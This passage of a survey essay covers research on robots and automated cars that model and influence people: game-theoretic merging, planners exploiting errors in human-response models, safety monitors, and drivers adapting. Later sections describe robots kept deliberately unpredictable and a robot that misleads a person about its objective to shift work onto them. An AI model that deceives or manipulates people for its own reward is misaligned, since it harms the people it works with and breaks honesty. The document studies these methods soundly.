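If the car cuts in and the driver brakes, neither would do better by changing only their own choice. The same is true if the car waits and the driver keeps going. Game theorists call each of these pairs of choices a *Nash equilibrium*. By dropping the full game, the Berkeley group avoided having to say which equilibrium to expect, but the leader-follower assumption still determines one, which in this example is the one that is better for the car.

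Whether that is reasonable depends on how quickly the car can show that it is committed. A car has a fair claim to be the leader if it is already halfway across the line, but not if it has only planned to cross, because the driver can't see the plan and may speed up to close the gap. The driver in the model never does this to discourage the car. Sadigh accepts that the model would fail in adversarial encounters, but argues that it is good enough for everyday ones. Motorway merging is an everyday task in which some drivers are mildly adversarial, so it isn't obvious whether the model is good enough for it.

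In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), including Sadigh, give the driver less information and more freedom. The car still moves first in each small time step, but the driver responds to its current action rather than to a complete plan. The driver is most likely to choose the best response but may choose another. Both the car and the driver value an action by its immediate benefit and by what it makes possible later. The driver can therefore speed up now because the car would then do better to wait.

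This driver is more believable, but the car still leads at every step, and the planner still has to solve one optimisation inside another. The 2025 work on persuasive trajectories leaves open who leads and who follows, so its planner would not assume that the approaching driver will brake.

### From one driver to a whole road

The 2016 planner deals with one driver at a time. Sadigh considered this a bigger limitation than the simple simulator, because it isn't clear how to describe several drivers who all react to the car and to one another. One line of later work studied the effect that many automated cars could have on traffic as a whole, rather than on individual drivers.

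*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) considers a three-lane road with both automated and human-driven cars. An automated car can follow another automated car much more closely than usual, so the order of the cars affects how many fit on the road. If the spacing is 10 metres between two automated cars and 30 metres otherwise, every six cars in a long line take up 180 metres when the two kinds alternate, but 140 metres when they travel in groups of three of a kind. An automated car that gets a human driver to move out from between two automated ones therefore makes room for more cars.

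Automated cars can also influence which routes people take. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes work in which a central planner sends automated cars along particular roads, taking into account that human drivers will then pick whichever route is quickest for them. The leader is now a fleet, and the followers are all the human drivers on the network. The merging car planned only for its own objective, while this planner chooses routes to reduce total delay, including that of the human drivers it influences.

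In one set of traffic simulations, automated cars whose users accepted somewhat longer routes cut average travel times by a factor of four. That figure compares the best arrangement with the worst one that purely selfish drivers could settle into, so the gain over ordinary traffic could be much smaller.

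## Planners that exploit errors in their model of the driver

The Berkeley car cuts in because its planner treats the driver's braking as certain. A planner can instead give each response a probability, and whether the car merges then depends on how often drivers fail to brake. With the same penalties as before, 4 for waiting and 100 for a crash, cutting in has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of not braking is below 4%.

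Suppose that 10% of drivers would fail to brake, but the response model predicts that only 1% would. The planner calculates an expected penalty of 1 for cutting in and 4 for waiting, so the car cuts in, and the true expected penalty is 10. The reverse error does less damage. If the model predicts 10% and the true figure is 1%, the car waits, with a penalty of 4, when cutting in would have had an expected penalty of 1.

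The first mistake is an instance of *model exploitation*, in which a planner chooses a plan because errors in the human response model make it look better than it is. This can happen even if the designers got the objective right. The planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, and it cannot distinguish a good plan from one whose outcome the model has overestimated.

### Why a wider search makes the problem worse

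A model can be right on average and still mislead a planner that compares many plans. Suppose the car can merge in ten slightly different ways, and each has a true 10% chance that the driver won't brake. The model's estimates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. For any one way of merging, the estimate falls below the 4% threshold about one time in fifteen. But the planner looks for the lowest of the ten estimates, which has about an even chance of being below 4%. With a hundred ways of merging, the lowest estimate is almost certain to be below 4%.

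This is a *selection effect*. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model overrates the best-looking of 10 plans by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 100 by about 2.5. In the example, the best-looking of 10 merges appears to have a risk of about 4%, and the best-looking of 100 appears to have none.

Real planners don't fit these assumptions exactly. Similar plans tend to share errors, so a hundred small variations on one merge behave like a much smaller number of independent plans. The overestimate also shrinks when plans really differ in quality. For the best of ten, it falls from 1.5 standard deviations to about 1.1 if the true values vary as much as the errors do, and to about 0.5 if they vary three times as much. On the other hand, response models learn mostly from ordinary driving, so their errors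 may be large and all in the same direction for manoeuvres that hardly anyone attempts, and an optimiser may choose those manoeuvres.

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that starts with five rough manoeuvres, such as an early or a late lane change, and uses a learned model to predict how the surrounding traffic would react to each. An optimiser then adjusts each manoeuvre to score better against that predicted traffic, without running the prediction again. The prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre moves further from the original, so the planner limits the search by penalising the distance between the two. The region where the prediction still roughly holds is called a *trust region*.

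Removing the penalty raised the car's progress score by 4.0 points on a benchmark of hard scenarios but lowered its score for keeping a safe time to collision by 6.3 points. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since the optimiser was exploiting predicted reactions that no longer applied. The safety score also fell by 6.7 points on a lane-change benchmark, but with only 30 scenarios in that benchmark, the drop amounts to about two scenarios.

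Distelzweig and colleagues also varied the number of starting manoeuvres. Using more than five brought slightly more progress on the hard scenarios, but also more collisions that were the car's fault. Their explanation is that the extra manoeuvres were riskier in themselves. A selection effect would produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Treating the car's plan as evidence about the driver

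A response model can also err in the planner's favour because it predicts something different from what the planner needs. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, write that a planner needs an answer to "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Researchers commonly train a model for this by giving it the path that one car took in recorded traffic and having it predict what nearby drivers did. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that such a model makes a planner too confident that people will yield.

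In 1,000 invented encounters, a human driver edges towards a lane in which another car is approaching. The approaching driver brakes in 900 of them and keeps going in 100. The merging drivers watch for braking, so they complete 891 merges in front of drivers who brake and only 9 in front of drivers who don't. They pull back in the other 100 encounters. Only 1% of the 900 completed merges therefore involve a driver who didn't brake.

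A model that learns from these records will predict a 1% chance that the other driver doesn't brake, given a completed merge. That is accurate for the records, where merges went through mostly *because* the other driver had braked. But if an automated car decides in advance to complete the merge whatever happens, the chance that the other driver doesn't brake is the full 10%.

In the notation of causal inference, the model has learned

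p(driver's response | car's path)

while the planner needs

p(driver's response | do(car's path))

The first expression treats the car's path as an *observation*, which also gives information about what the driver was doing. The second treats it as an *intervention*, in which the car follows the path regardless of the driver. Tang and colleagues say the first describes a driver who knows the car's plan in advance, but a real driver sees only the part the car has already carried out. The 2016 Berkeley planner was designed on the assumption that the driver knows the car's short-term plan. A model trained on recorded paths can come to include a similar assumption without anyone choosing it.

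Replanning reduces the danger because the car can still pull back if the driver doesn't brake. But by then the planner has already started a merge that it would have rejected at the true 10%, and the car may not have time to back out.

Tang and colleagues demonstrated the difference between a conditional prediction and an intervention by simulating two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot planned to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and cross first. In the conditional prediction, the driver always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers simulated the plan as an intervention, the driver sometimes didn't yield, and drivers who did yield started slowing much later than predicted.

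The researchers had derived this prediction from the same rules that governed the simulated driver, so more data would not have corrected it. Under those rules, a slower car that speeds up towards the crossing usually has the right of way. The robot's acceleration was therefore evidence that the other driver had already slowed down.

In real traffic, nobody knows how drivers would have responded to a different path, so the researchers tested for the error indirectly. A car's movement four seconds from now can't affect how another driver moves in the next two. If the later part of the car's path improves a model's prediction of the driver's first two seconds, the model must be using the path as evidence of what the driver did. The researchers tested Trajectron++, a leading prediction model at the time, on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. They split the car's six-second path into three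 equal parts and measured how much each part reduced the average error for the first two seconds. The last four seconds supplied about 39% of the reduction. When the researchers blocked the connection that let the model use the whole path from the start, that share fell to zero.

The faulty version would have scored better on an ordinary accuracy test. One such score is based on the probability the model gave to the drivers' actual movements. Knowing the car's path improved that score by 13.4% with the connection open and by 4.8% with it blocked. The recorded cars had reacted to the drivers around them, so their paths contained information about those drivers. A planner can't use that information because it hasn't yet chosen its path.

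Tang and colleagues didn't let either version control a car, so they couldn't say how many bad decisions the fault would cause. Passing their check is also necessary but not sufficient, because people may merge mainly in front of drivers who look willing to let them in. If the model doesn't receive the cues the merging drivers relied on, even the start of a merge is evidence that the other driver was willing.

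One remedy is to predict step by step. The model fixes the car's next movement, predicts how everyone reacts to what has happened so far, and repeats. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) predicts reactions by running a traffic simulation for each candidate plan. The predictor in *INTERACT* also works step by step. Distelzweig and colleagues call this conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention, because nobody in the predicted scene can react to a movement the car hasn't made yet.

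### How much predicted reactions change the plan

A biased prediction does no harm if the planner would have chosen the same plan anyway. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, measured how often the choice changes. The predictor in the study produces six possible futures for a scene, each pairing a path for the car with paths for the traffic, such as "the car goes" with "cross traffic yields". When the planner considers a plan, it gives more weight to futures in which the car moves similarly, so in effect it uses the plan as evidence about the traffic. Wang compared this planner with a version that broke the learned pairing but left each side's predicted paths and probabilities unchanged.

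Across 1,400 recorded scenes and 12 trained models, breaking the pairing changed 3.0% of the planner's choices. The share rose to 8.1% at a setting that gave more weight to closely matching futures. Standard accuracy measures were identical with and without the pairing because they score each road user separately.

In one scene, the planner with the pairing chose to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, with a predicted cost of 0.89. Without the pairing, it chose 1 metre per second squared. Measured against the recorded traffic, the harder acceleration had a cost of 1.30 and the gentler one 0.92. Recorded traffic can't make room for a car that drives differently, so the true cost of either plan is unknown and the result only suggests exploitation. Over all the scenes, Wang couldn't establish whether the pairing itself helped or harmed.

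Distelzweig and colleagues compared types of prediction in a simulation where the other traffic reacts to the car. On the hard scenarios, predictions that took the car's plan into account did no better overall than learned predictions that ignored it. On the 30 lane changes, however, the predictions that used the plan raised the score from 84.7 to 89.1, mainly because the car made faster progress. Predicting reactions therefore seems most useful in the encounters where a wrong prediction is also most dangerous.

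### Restricting what the planner may count on

Most remedies restrict the response model so that the planner can't rely on unusually helpful reactions. The strictest version guards against anything the driver could do. In the merge example, such a planner always waits. If only 1% of drivers would fail to brake, waiting leaves the car 3 worse off per merge, but it protects the car if the true figure is 10%.

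Assuming that people won't react at all also stops the planner from relying on them to brake, but this assumption made robots freeze in crowds. A planner called BIBeR uses learned reactions, but one version first filters its candidate plans on the assumption that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. This version scored higher than the one without the filter on all five benchmarks for which Distelzweig and colleagues give results, including 83.0 versus 79.6 on the hard scenarios. Restricting the planner's options can therefore improve performance when the learned reactions are unreliable.

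Other restrictions apply to the plans. Tang and colleagues recommend detecting plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner can't exploit predictions about them. The trust region in *INTERACT* has a similar purpose, but when its penalty was five times the usual level, the car lost 2.5 points of progress on the hard scenarios and became no safer.

#### Lowering confidence when the driver deviates

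In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) restrict the driver model inside a safety monitor, a separate program that overrides the planner when a collision is almost unavoidable. To decide when to intervene, the monitor calculates which situations the car could not escape if the other driver made the worst possible move. The result depends on which moves the monitor counts as possible, and if it includes everything the other vehicle can physically do, it intervenes very often.

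Their monitor guards only against moves that are sufficiently likely under a leader-follower model, and it includes more of them when the driver stops behaving as the model predicts. The model makes the probability of a manoeuvre proportional to exp(β × its total reward). The Berkeley group used the same formula to learn a driver's reward, but without β, which represents how closely the driver follows the model. Suppose braking gives the driver a total reward 2 higher than keeping going. If β is 20, the driver practically always brakes. If β is 1, the driver keeps going 12% of the time, and if β is 0.1, 45% of the time. The monitor keeps a probability for each of these three values of β, and for whether the driver is leading or following, and updates them as it observes the driver. Surprising behaviour makes a low β more probable, so more moves become likely enough to guard against.

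The researchers compared four monitors in simulated merges into a roundabout. One type of simulated driver followed the leader-follower model, and another was distracted and ignored the car. The override rate is how often each monitor took control.

| Moves the monitor guarded against | Override rate, driver who follows the model | Override rate, distracted driver | Collisions with distracted driver |
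|---|---|---|---|
| Anything physically possible | 23.3 | 42.1 | 0 |
| Likely moves if drivers never react to the car, with confidence updates | 24.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Likely moves under the leader-follower model, without confidence updates | Not reported | 11.3 | 25% |
| Likely moves under the leader-follower model, with confidence updates | 4.7 | 41.7 | 0 |

The strictest monitor caused freezing again. In one merge, it made the car give up even though the driver was making room. The monitor that assumed drivers don't react to the car did no better. A driver who made room didn't fit its model, so its confidence in the model stayed low and it guarded against nearly anything the driver might do.

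Relying on the leader-follower model without checking it was dangerous, while the version that updated its confidence in the model avoided collisions and interfered much less with drivers who fitted it. But each result comes from about 20 runs, and a distracted driver who never reacts is fairly easy to recognise. The monitor has no warning when a driver behaves as predicted until they glance at a phone. It makes the car more cautious only after the driver deviates from the prediction, so it helps only if the car can still get out of the way.

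Even this monitor was more cautious than people are. A replay of 200 recorded encounters between human drivers showed that some drivers had entered situations the monitor would have treated as unsafe.

#### Influence with a way out

A robot can instead try to influence someone only while it has a safe fallback. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy trained a robot to do this in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024). In a simulated game, the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision while an opponent tries to stop it. A learned model predicts several possible human responses to the robot's plan, and the opponent may take any action within the range of the reasonably likely ones. The robot therefore learns to influence people only where it could cope with the worst response in that range.

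Pandya and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms rather than cars. A robot and a simulated human each reached for one of two mugs and two bottles on a table, and the human usually switched to the other kind of object if the robot seemed to be going for the same kind. Over 1,000 trials per method, they found:

| Method | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
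| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Guards against any possible action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Guards against likely actions, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Guards against likely responses to the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The robot that used its influence was about a quarter faster than the next best. It had a few more collisions than the two more cautious robots, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Guarding against every possible action caused much less freezing here than in the roundabout, perhaps because the robot had four objects to choose from and the human soon moved out of the way. The method that used influence took 61 hours to train, compared with 5 for the strictest method.

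The method protects the robot only against responses that the predictor considers likely enough. When Pandya and colleagues replaced the human with one who never changed objects, collisions stayed at 1.8%, and in one example the robot tried to make the human switch, then took a different object. With a human who always reached for whatever the robot seemed to be heading for, collisions rose to 3.8%. The predictor had learned from people who avoided the robot's choice, so it could underestimate the chance that someone would do the opposite. In the merge example, the same method would let the car edge over while it could still return to its lane, but the car would be unprepared for a driver who speeds up if the predictor had ruled that out.

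### Tests that hide the error

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that researchers commonly test these planners on simulated drivers. Some of those drivers replay recorded paths and can't react to the car. Others follow simple models, such as reward maximisation, that are known to misrepresent how people drive. If the simulated driver follows the same model as the planner, the test can't reveal that model's errors, because the simulated driver will react as the model predicts even where a real driver wouldn't. The distracted driver in the roundabout and the contrary human at the table were informative because they broke the planner's assumptions, but researchers had to think of those cases first.

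The same problem can arise in recommender systems. When a feed ranks more than a thousand candidate posts by predicted engagement, the top of the ranking will tend to include posts whose appeal it has overestimated. Users' real reactions can correct many of those errors. A recommender that learns by trial and error on simulated users doesn't get that correction during training, so it can learn to cause reactions that only the simulated users would have.

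Tests with real people can expose these errors, but a short test measures only how people respond at first. Sagheb and colleagues point out that a driver who brakes the first few times a car cuts in may later speed up to keep it out, so a model that was accurate at the start can later overestimate how often the driver will brake.

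## Drivers who learn to resist or anticipate the car

Sagheb and colleagues tested how long a car can keep influencing the same person. Each participant met an automated car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's planner used the leader-follower design of the 2016 Berkeley car and treated every encounter as a new game. Its response model was therefore *static*, meaning that it predicted the same reaction to the same situation on the last encounter as on the first.

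The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the person down and penalized it for collisions. The study therefore measures how well a car can influence people when it is rewarded for it, rather than how it would affect them in ordinary driving, where slowing someone down would be useful only if it helped the car make progress.

Ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Everyone earned points for progress and lost points for collisions. By the last encounter, the online participants passed the car more often, and the simulator drivers got further along the road.

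| Setting | Online: passing, first encounter against last | Simulator: progress, first encounter against last |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.58, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.84, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.16, p = 0.25 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |
| All three | Z = −5.80, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.95, p < 0.001 |

The further Z or t is from zero, the harder it is to explain the change by chance. The car's influence faded everywhere except at the online roundabout, where it had little influence to begin with. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. In the simulator, the car's influence faded at the roundabout too.

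Participants practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so better handling of the simulator probably doesn't explain the improvement. But this practice didn't teach them to get around another car, and the study didn't compare the automated car with one that wasn't designed to influence drivers. So some of the improvement may have come from general experience with traffic.

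### Drivers' habits around automated cars

People can also learn to exploit a car that is too cautious. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), online players crossed a one-lane bridge 20 times while an automated car tried to cross from the other end. Players earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds it took, and whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way. In the control group, the automated car backed off whenever a player drove at it. Sixteen of the 18 players took advantage of this, all of them more than once.

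A second group faced a car that retaliated by blocking the bridge for 18 seconds in the round after a player forced it back. Of the 31 players who forced this car back once, 14 never did so again. The car regained some influence by giving players a reason to expect a penalty. It also sounded its horn, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the noise.

There are anecdotes of similar behaviour on real streets. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people who block Waymo's driverless taxis by exploiting software that keeps a taxi still when someone is too close. But these people were on foot or on bikes, and some were attacking the car.

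In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed how 50 people in a simulator drove through a four-way intersection with three kinds of automated car. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human decisions about when to yield. People went first in 151 of 199 trials with the yielding car, 116 of 200 with the imitating car and 10 of 195 with the car that never yielded. Most of that difference follows directly from what the cars did, but people also used the pedals differently. In one situation, they braked as the yielding and imitating cars passed in front of them, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded, apparently because it would soon be out of the way. The analysis doesn't show whether these responses changed with experience.

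Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, came closer to testing for a change of habit. They had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway where automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the other traffic. With more trucks, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. It fell because they spent more of that time behind trucks, where they always left more room. At the highest level, they spent 48% of their following time behind a truck, up from 8%. The gap they kept behind each type of vehicle did not change, so the fall wasn't a sign of growing caution.

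Each person's four drives took place within about an hour, and the trucks weren't trying to influence anyone, so slower changes remain possible. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier simulator studies in which drivers followed more closely when near automated vehicles. Settling the question would take data that follow drivers over time as automated cars become more common. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), such data don't exist at scale.

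### A fast variable and a slow one

Sagheb and colleagues blame the fading in their own study on the static response model, and they propose one with two hidden variables. The fast variable, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The slow variable, φ, is the rule by which that strategy changes. A driver's rule might at first be to turn defensive when the car merges, and after several merges it might become to speed up instead. In outline:

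person's action = π(situation, z)

next z = fast update(situation, both sides' actions, z, φ)

next φ = slow update(situation, both sides' actions, φ)

The car's actions appear in both updates. By merging now, the car changes the traffic in front of it, the driver's current strategy, and how the driver will react to later merges. The planner can't observe z or φ, so it keeps a probability for each possible value and revises it after watching the driver. It then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters. Earlier planners are simplified versions of this one. Some keep z but hold φ fixed, while the leader-follower planner drops φ and assumes the driver already knows the car's plan.

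One of the paper's simulated drivers shows what the slow variable adds. This driver starts as the follower and yields, but if the car merges in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts acting as the leader and expects the car to give way. Suppose, as in the earlier merge example, that the car avoids a penalty of 4 each time it merges in front of a yielding driver. A car that merges every time avoids a total of 16 over four encounters before the driver stops yielding, while a car that merges every other time never triggers the switch and avoids 200 over a hundred encounters. A planner that considers one encounter at a time can't find the second plan, because holding back has no value within a single encounter.

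Over 100 encounters with such drivers, the long-term planner slowed them more than the leader-follower planner did and had fewer collisions. However, the simulated driver could play only two roles, leader or follower, and those were the same two values the long-term planner's φ could take. The planner wouldn't have that advantage on a road.

### Influence kept up by unpredictability

Planning over both variables takes a great deal of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues also derived a simpler version that looks one step ahead. In this version, φ is the person's estimate of what the robot is trying to achieve. The robot's reward becomes

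λ × (person's uncertainty about the robot's objective) + ordinary reward

The robot gets a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about it, whereas the Berkeley car that probed drivers got a similar bonus for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver. If the person is trying to tell whether the robot is bold or cautious, the robot's bonus is largest when the person thinks both are equally likely.

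The penalties in the earlier merge example show why this helps the robot. The driver's penalty was 3 for braking and 100 for a crash. A driver who is sure that the car will give way does best to keep going. If the driver thinks there is more than a 3% chance that the car won't give way, braking is the better choice. The car can therefore give way often and still make people yield, as long as they can't tell when it will. According to the paper, drivers are unsure whether the robot is trying to avoid collisions.

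The researchers tested this version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone had to reverse. One of the drone's two controllers used the leader-follower model and always gave way at the same distance. The other switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was very close. Each person encountered the drone 25 times under each controller.

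The unpredictable drone spent much less time reversing than the predictable one (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but the increase in its reversing time between the first eight encounters and the last eight could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The unpredictable drone sometimes let people come closer before it gave way, which may also have reduced its reversing time, regardless of what they believed about it.

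The second study tested the full long-term planner on a simulated highway and intersection. Twenty people drove 30 times against each of three controllers in each setting. The first controller was the leader-follower planner, and the second was the same planner with random noise added to its steering and acceleration. The automated car was again rewarded for slowing people down.

People made the least progress against the long-term planner in both settings. The type of controller clearly affected their progress, both on the highway (F(1, 599) = 97.7) and at the intersection (F(1, 599) = 25.9; p < 0.001 for both). The long-term planner also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy controller. These tests compare averages over all the encounters, so they can't show on their own that the influence lasted. The example drives are better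 evidence that it did, since the car was still crossing the intersection first at the end of the 30 encounters.

Participants found the long-term planner harder to predict than either of the other controllers, even the one with random noise, and said they had to change their own driving more. People can still see which lane a wobbling car is moving into, so the uncertainty that mattered was probably about what the car would do next, not its exact path. The opposite policy, legible motion, has a robot move so that people can tell early what it is going to do.

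### The protection that drivers lose

In the first study, the car's influence faded as drivers learned from experience how it behaved and adjusted their driving. This protected them even if they didn't know how its planner worked, and no regulator or engineer had to notice that the car was slowing them down. A planner that models drivers' learning can remove this protection, because it can choose actions that affect what they learn. If the car would lose its influence once drivers understood it, the planner searches for actions that keep them from understanding it.

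Even against a static planner, this protection doesn't help a driver who meets the car only once. A driver who has learned to speed up and close the gap may also be more dangerous to everyone else.

That second problem is central to Sagheb and colleagues' argument for modelling long-term influence. They think some influence is inevitable wherever people and robots share a space. A car that merges in front of the same people every day may gradually make them aggressive, even if no one intended it. A planner with a static model can't predict that change and so can't avoid it. With a slow variable in the model, a planner could predict that a merge which saves time today will lead to worse driving next month, and avoid that merge.

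This is a good argument for having the model, but the experiments don't test that use of it. The paper uses the word "regulating" for influence, but its studies measure whether the robot keeps its influence. In the driving studies, the car was rewarded when people drove more slowly. The drone was rewarded for its own speed, and none of the rewards included the person's interests. The slow variable could protect drivers or work against them, depending on the objective. Designers could also use the variable to check a finished plan for long-term effects without letting the planner search for those effects, though the planner then couldn't correct them by itself.

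The studies also paired one robot with one person, and the researchers say it isn't clear how well the method would scale to more. In traffic, a driver might meet different cars each day that all run the same software. What the driver learned from one car would apply to the rest, but each car would have little data on that driver unless the fleet pooled its records.

### Robots that take advantage of trust

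Unpredictability works by stopping people from learning a robot's objective, but a robot can also gain by letting them learn the wrong one. Losey and Sadigh (2019) illustrate this in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* with a person and a robot who set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry at once. Both score 1 for every plate on the table at the end, and each loses c × (number of plates they carry)² per round. The robot's c is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, but the person doesn't know the robot's.

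If the person knew it, the robot would carry two plates in each round. The robot would score 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the person would score 4. Suppose instead that the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A trusting person assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence anyone. For such a robot, one plate is worth 1 − c and two are worth 2 − 4c, so it would bring just one only if c were above ⅓. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second round. The table ends up with three plates instead of four. The robot scores 2.8 and the person 2, so the robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2.

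A person who suspects the trick can avoid it only if they already know something about the robot. If they have good reason to think that carrying plates is easy for the robot, seeing it carry only one doesn't change their mind, and the robot does best to carry all four. If they start with no idea how hard carrying is for the robot, they still end up carrying two.

Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers use a keyboard to balance a pole on a moving cart, which a virtual robot also pushed. The robot helped throughout some trials, but in others the researchers had it unbalance the pole at the start so that the person would take over. In those trials, people did more of the work and the pole stayed upright for less time. When asked whether the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, they gave the unbalancing robot an average of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot. The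 unbalancing robot did have that goal, though it also had a reward for getting the person involved. People were about equally confident that they understood the robot in both cases (5.05 and 5.45), so they had been misled without noticing.

Misleading someone need not make them worse off. In a simulation where a person and a robot pushed a table together, the robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to push more. The pair were better off overall than with a robot that pushed towards the goal from the start. However, the simulated people had begun by badly underestimating how burdensome effort was for the robot, so some of what they learned was true. Losey and Sadigh suggest using the method in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do.

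### Influence that helps people perform better

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) also wanted influence to be helpful. They trained a program to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. The program learned from recordings of people playing with each other, without any practice against people or a simulator. In the recordings for the first tasks, no player successfully steered the other in the way those tasks required.

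The program found ways to do it by combining pieces of different games. In one recording, a player changed plans and put a plate down on a counter. In others, players picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. From these, the program learned to leave a plate beside its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. That was better for the team because the partner stood closer to the delivery counter.

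A second version estimated the partner's current strategy from their recent moves. In its task, soup made only with tomatoes was worth double. When the partner headed for the onions, the program stood in the way, and once the partner turned to the tomatoes, it went back to its own work. With ten human partners, both versions scored higher than programs that imitated human players. The researchers also paired the second version and its rivals with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the programs did about equally well, which suggests that the second version had done better with people because it changed what they did.

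An adaptation like this could last for a different reason than in the driving studies. A partner who learns to fetch tomatoes scores higher, so understanding what the program is doing gives them no reason to stop. But the slowed drivers lost points by yielding, and they resisted once they knew how.

Whether this was an improvement depends on the scoring, because the researchers had changed the value of the soups, and people who played by the ordinary rules had no reason to prefer tomatoes. Telling them about the change might have worked as well as blocking their path. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because a program with the wrong objective, or with less knowledge than its partner, could use the same methods to make the partner perform worse.

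## Robot motion designed to show what the robot will do

Sagheb and colleagues' drone kept its influence over people by being hard to predict. Many roboticists recommend the opposite, legible motion, which shows people what the robot will do. Legible motion also influences people, because the robot chooses its path partly for its effect on what they believe. But it seems much less objectionable than cutting in on a driver.

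### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects it to do. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

Moving predictably can conflict with showing the goal early. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line, but the first half of that line looks much like a reach for the other bottle. If the hand swings out to the right, it departs from the expected path but reveals the robot's goal sooner.

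To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of how an observer guesses. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let V(q, G) be the lowest cost, in the observer's eyes, of getting from point q to goal G. The observer then gives each goal a probability:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V(start, G) − V(current position, G)) × P(G)

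P(G) is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved. The exponent measures progress toward G and grows as the rest of the trip gets easier. A goal therefore gains probability when the robot has made more progress toward it than toward the other goals. This formula is a human response model that predicts a belief instead of an action.

The planner scores a path by the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement:

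legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

### Two bottles in numbers

Suppose the bottles are 20 centimetres apart and the hand starts 30 centimetres away, midway between them. Measure distance in units of 10 centimetres, and let the cost of reaching a goal be half the squared distance to it. If both bottles seem equally likely at first, the formula reduces to

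P(right bottle) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2x))

where x is how far the hand has moved to the right of the middle. The hand's forward progress drops out because it brings both bottles closer by the same amount. Now compare a straight reach with one that swings slightly beyond the right bottle and comes back to it:

| Part of the movement completed | Straight reach: x | P(right) | Curved reach: x | P(right) |
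|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.25 | 62% | 0.63 | 78% |
| Half | 0.50 | 73% | 1.00 | 88% |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 82% | 1.13 | 90% |

With f(t) = T − t, the straight reach has a legibility of 0.65 and the curved one 0.77. Dragan and Srinivasa penalise a path by adding up the squared speed along it, and this penalty is about 13% higher for the curved reach. Their planner found the exaggerated movement by maximising the legibility score, without being given a rule for exaggerating, much as the Berkeley car found its manoeuvres.

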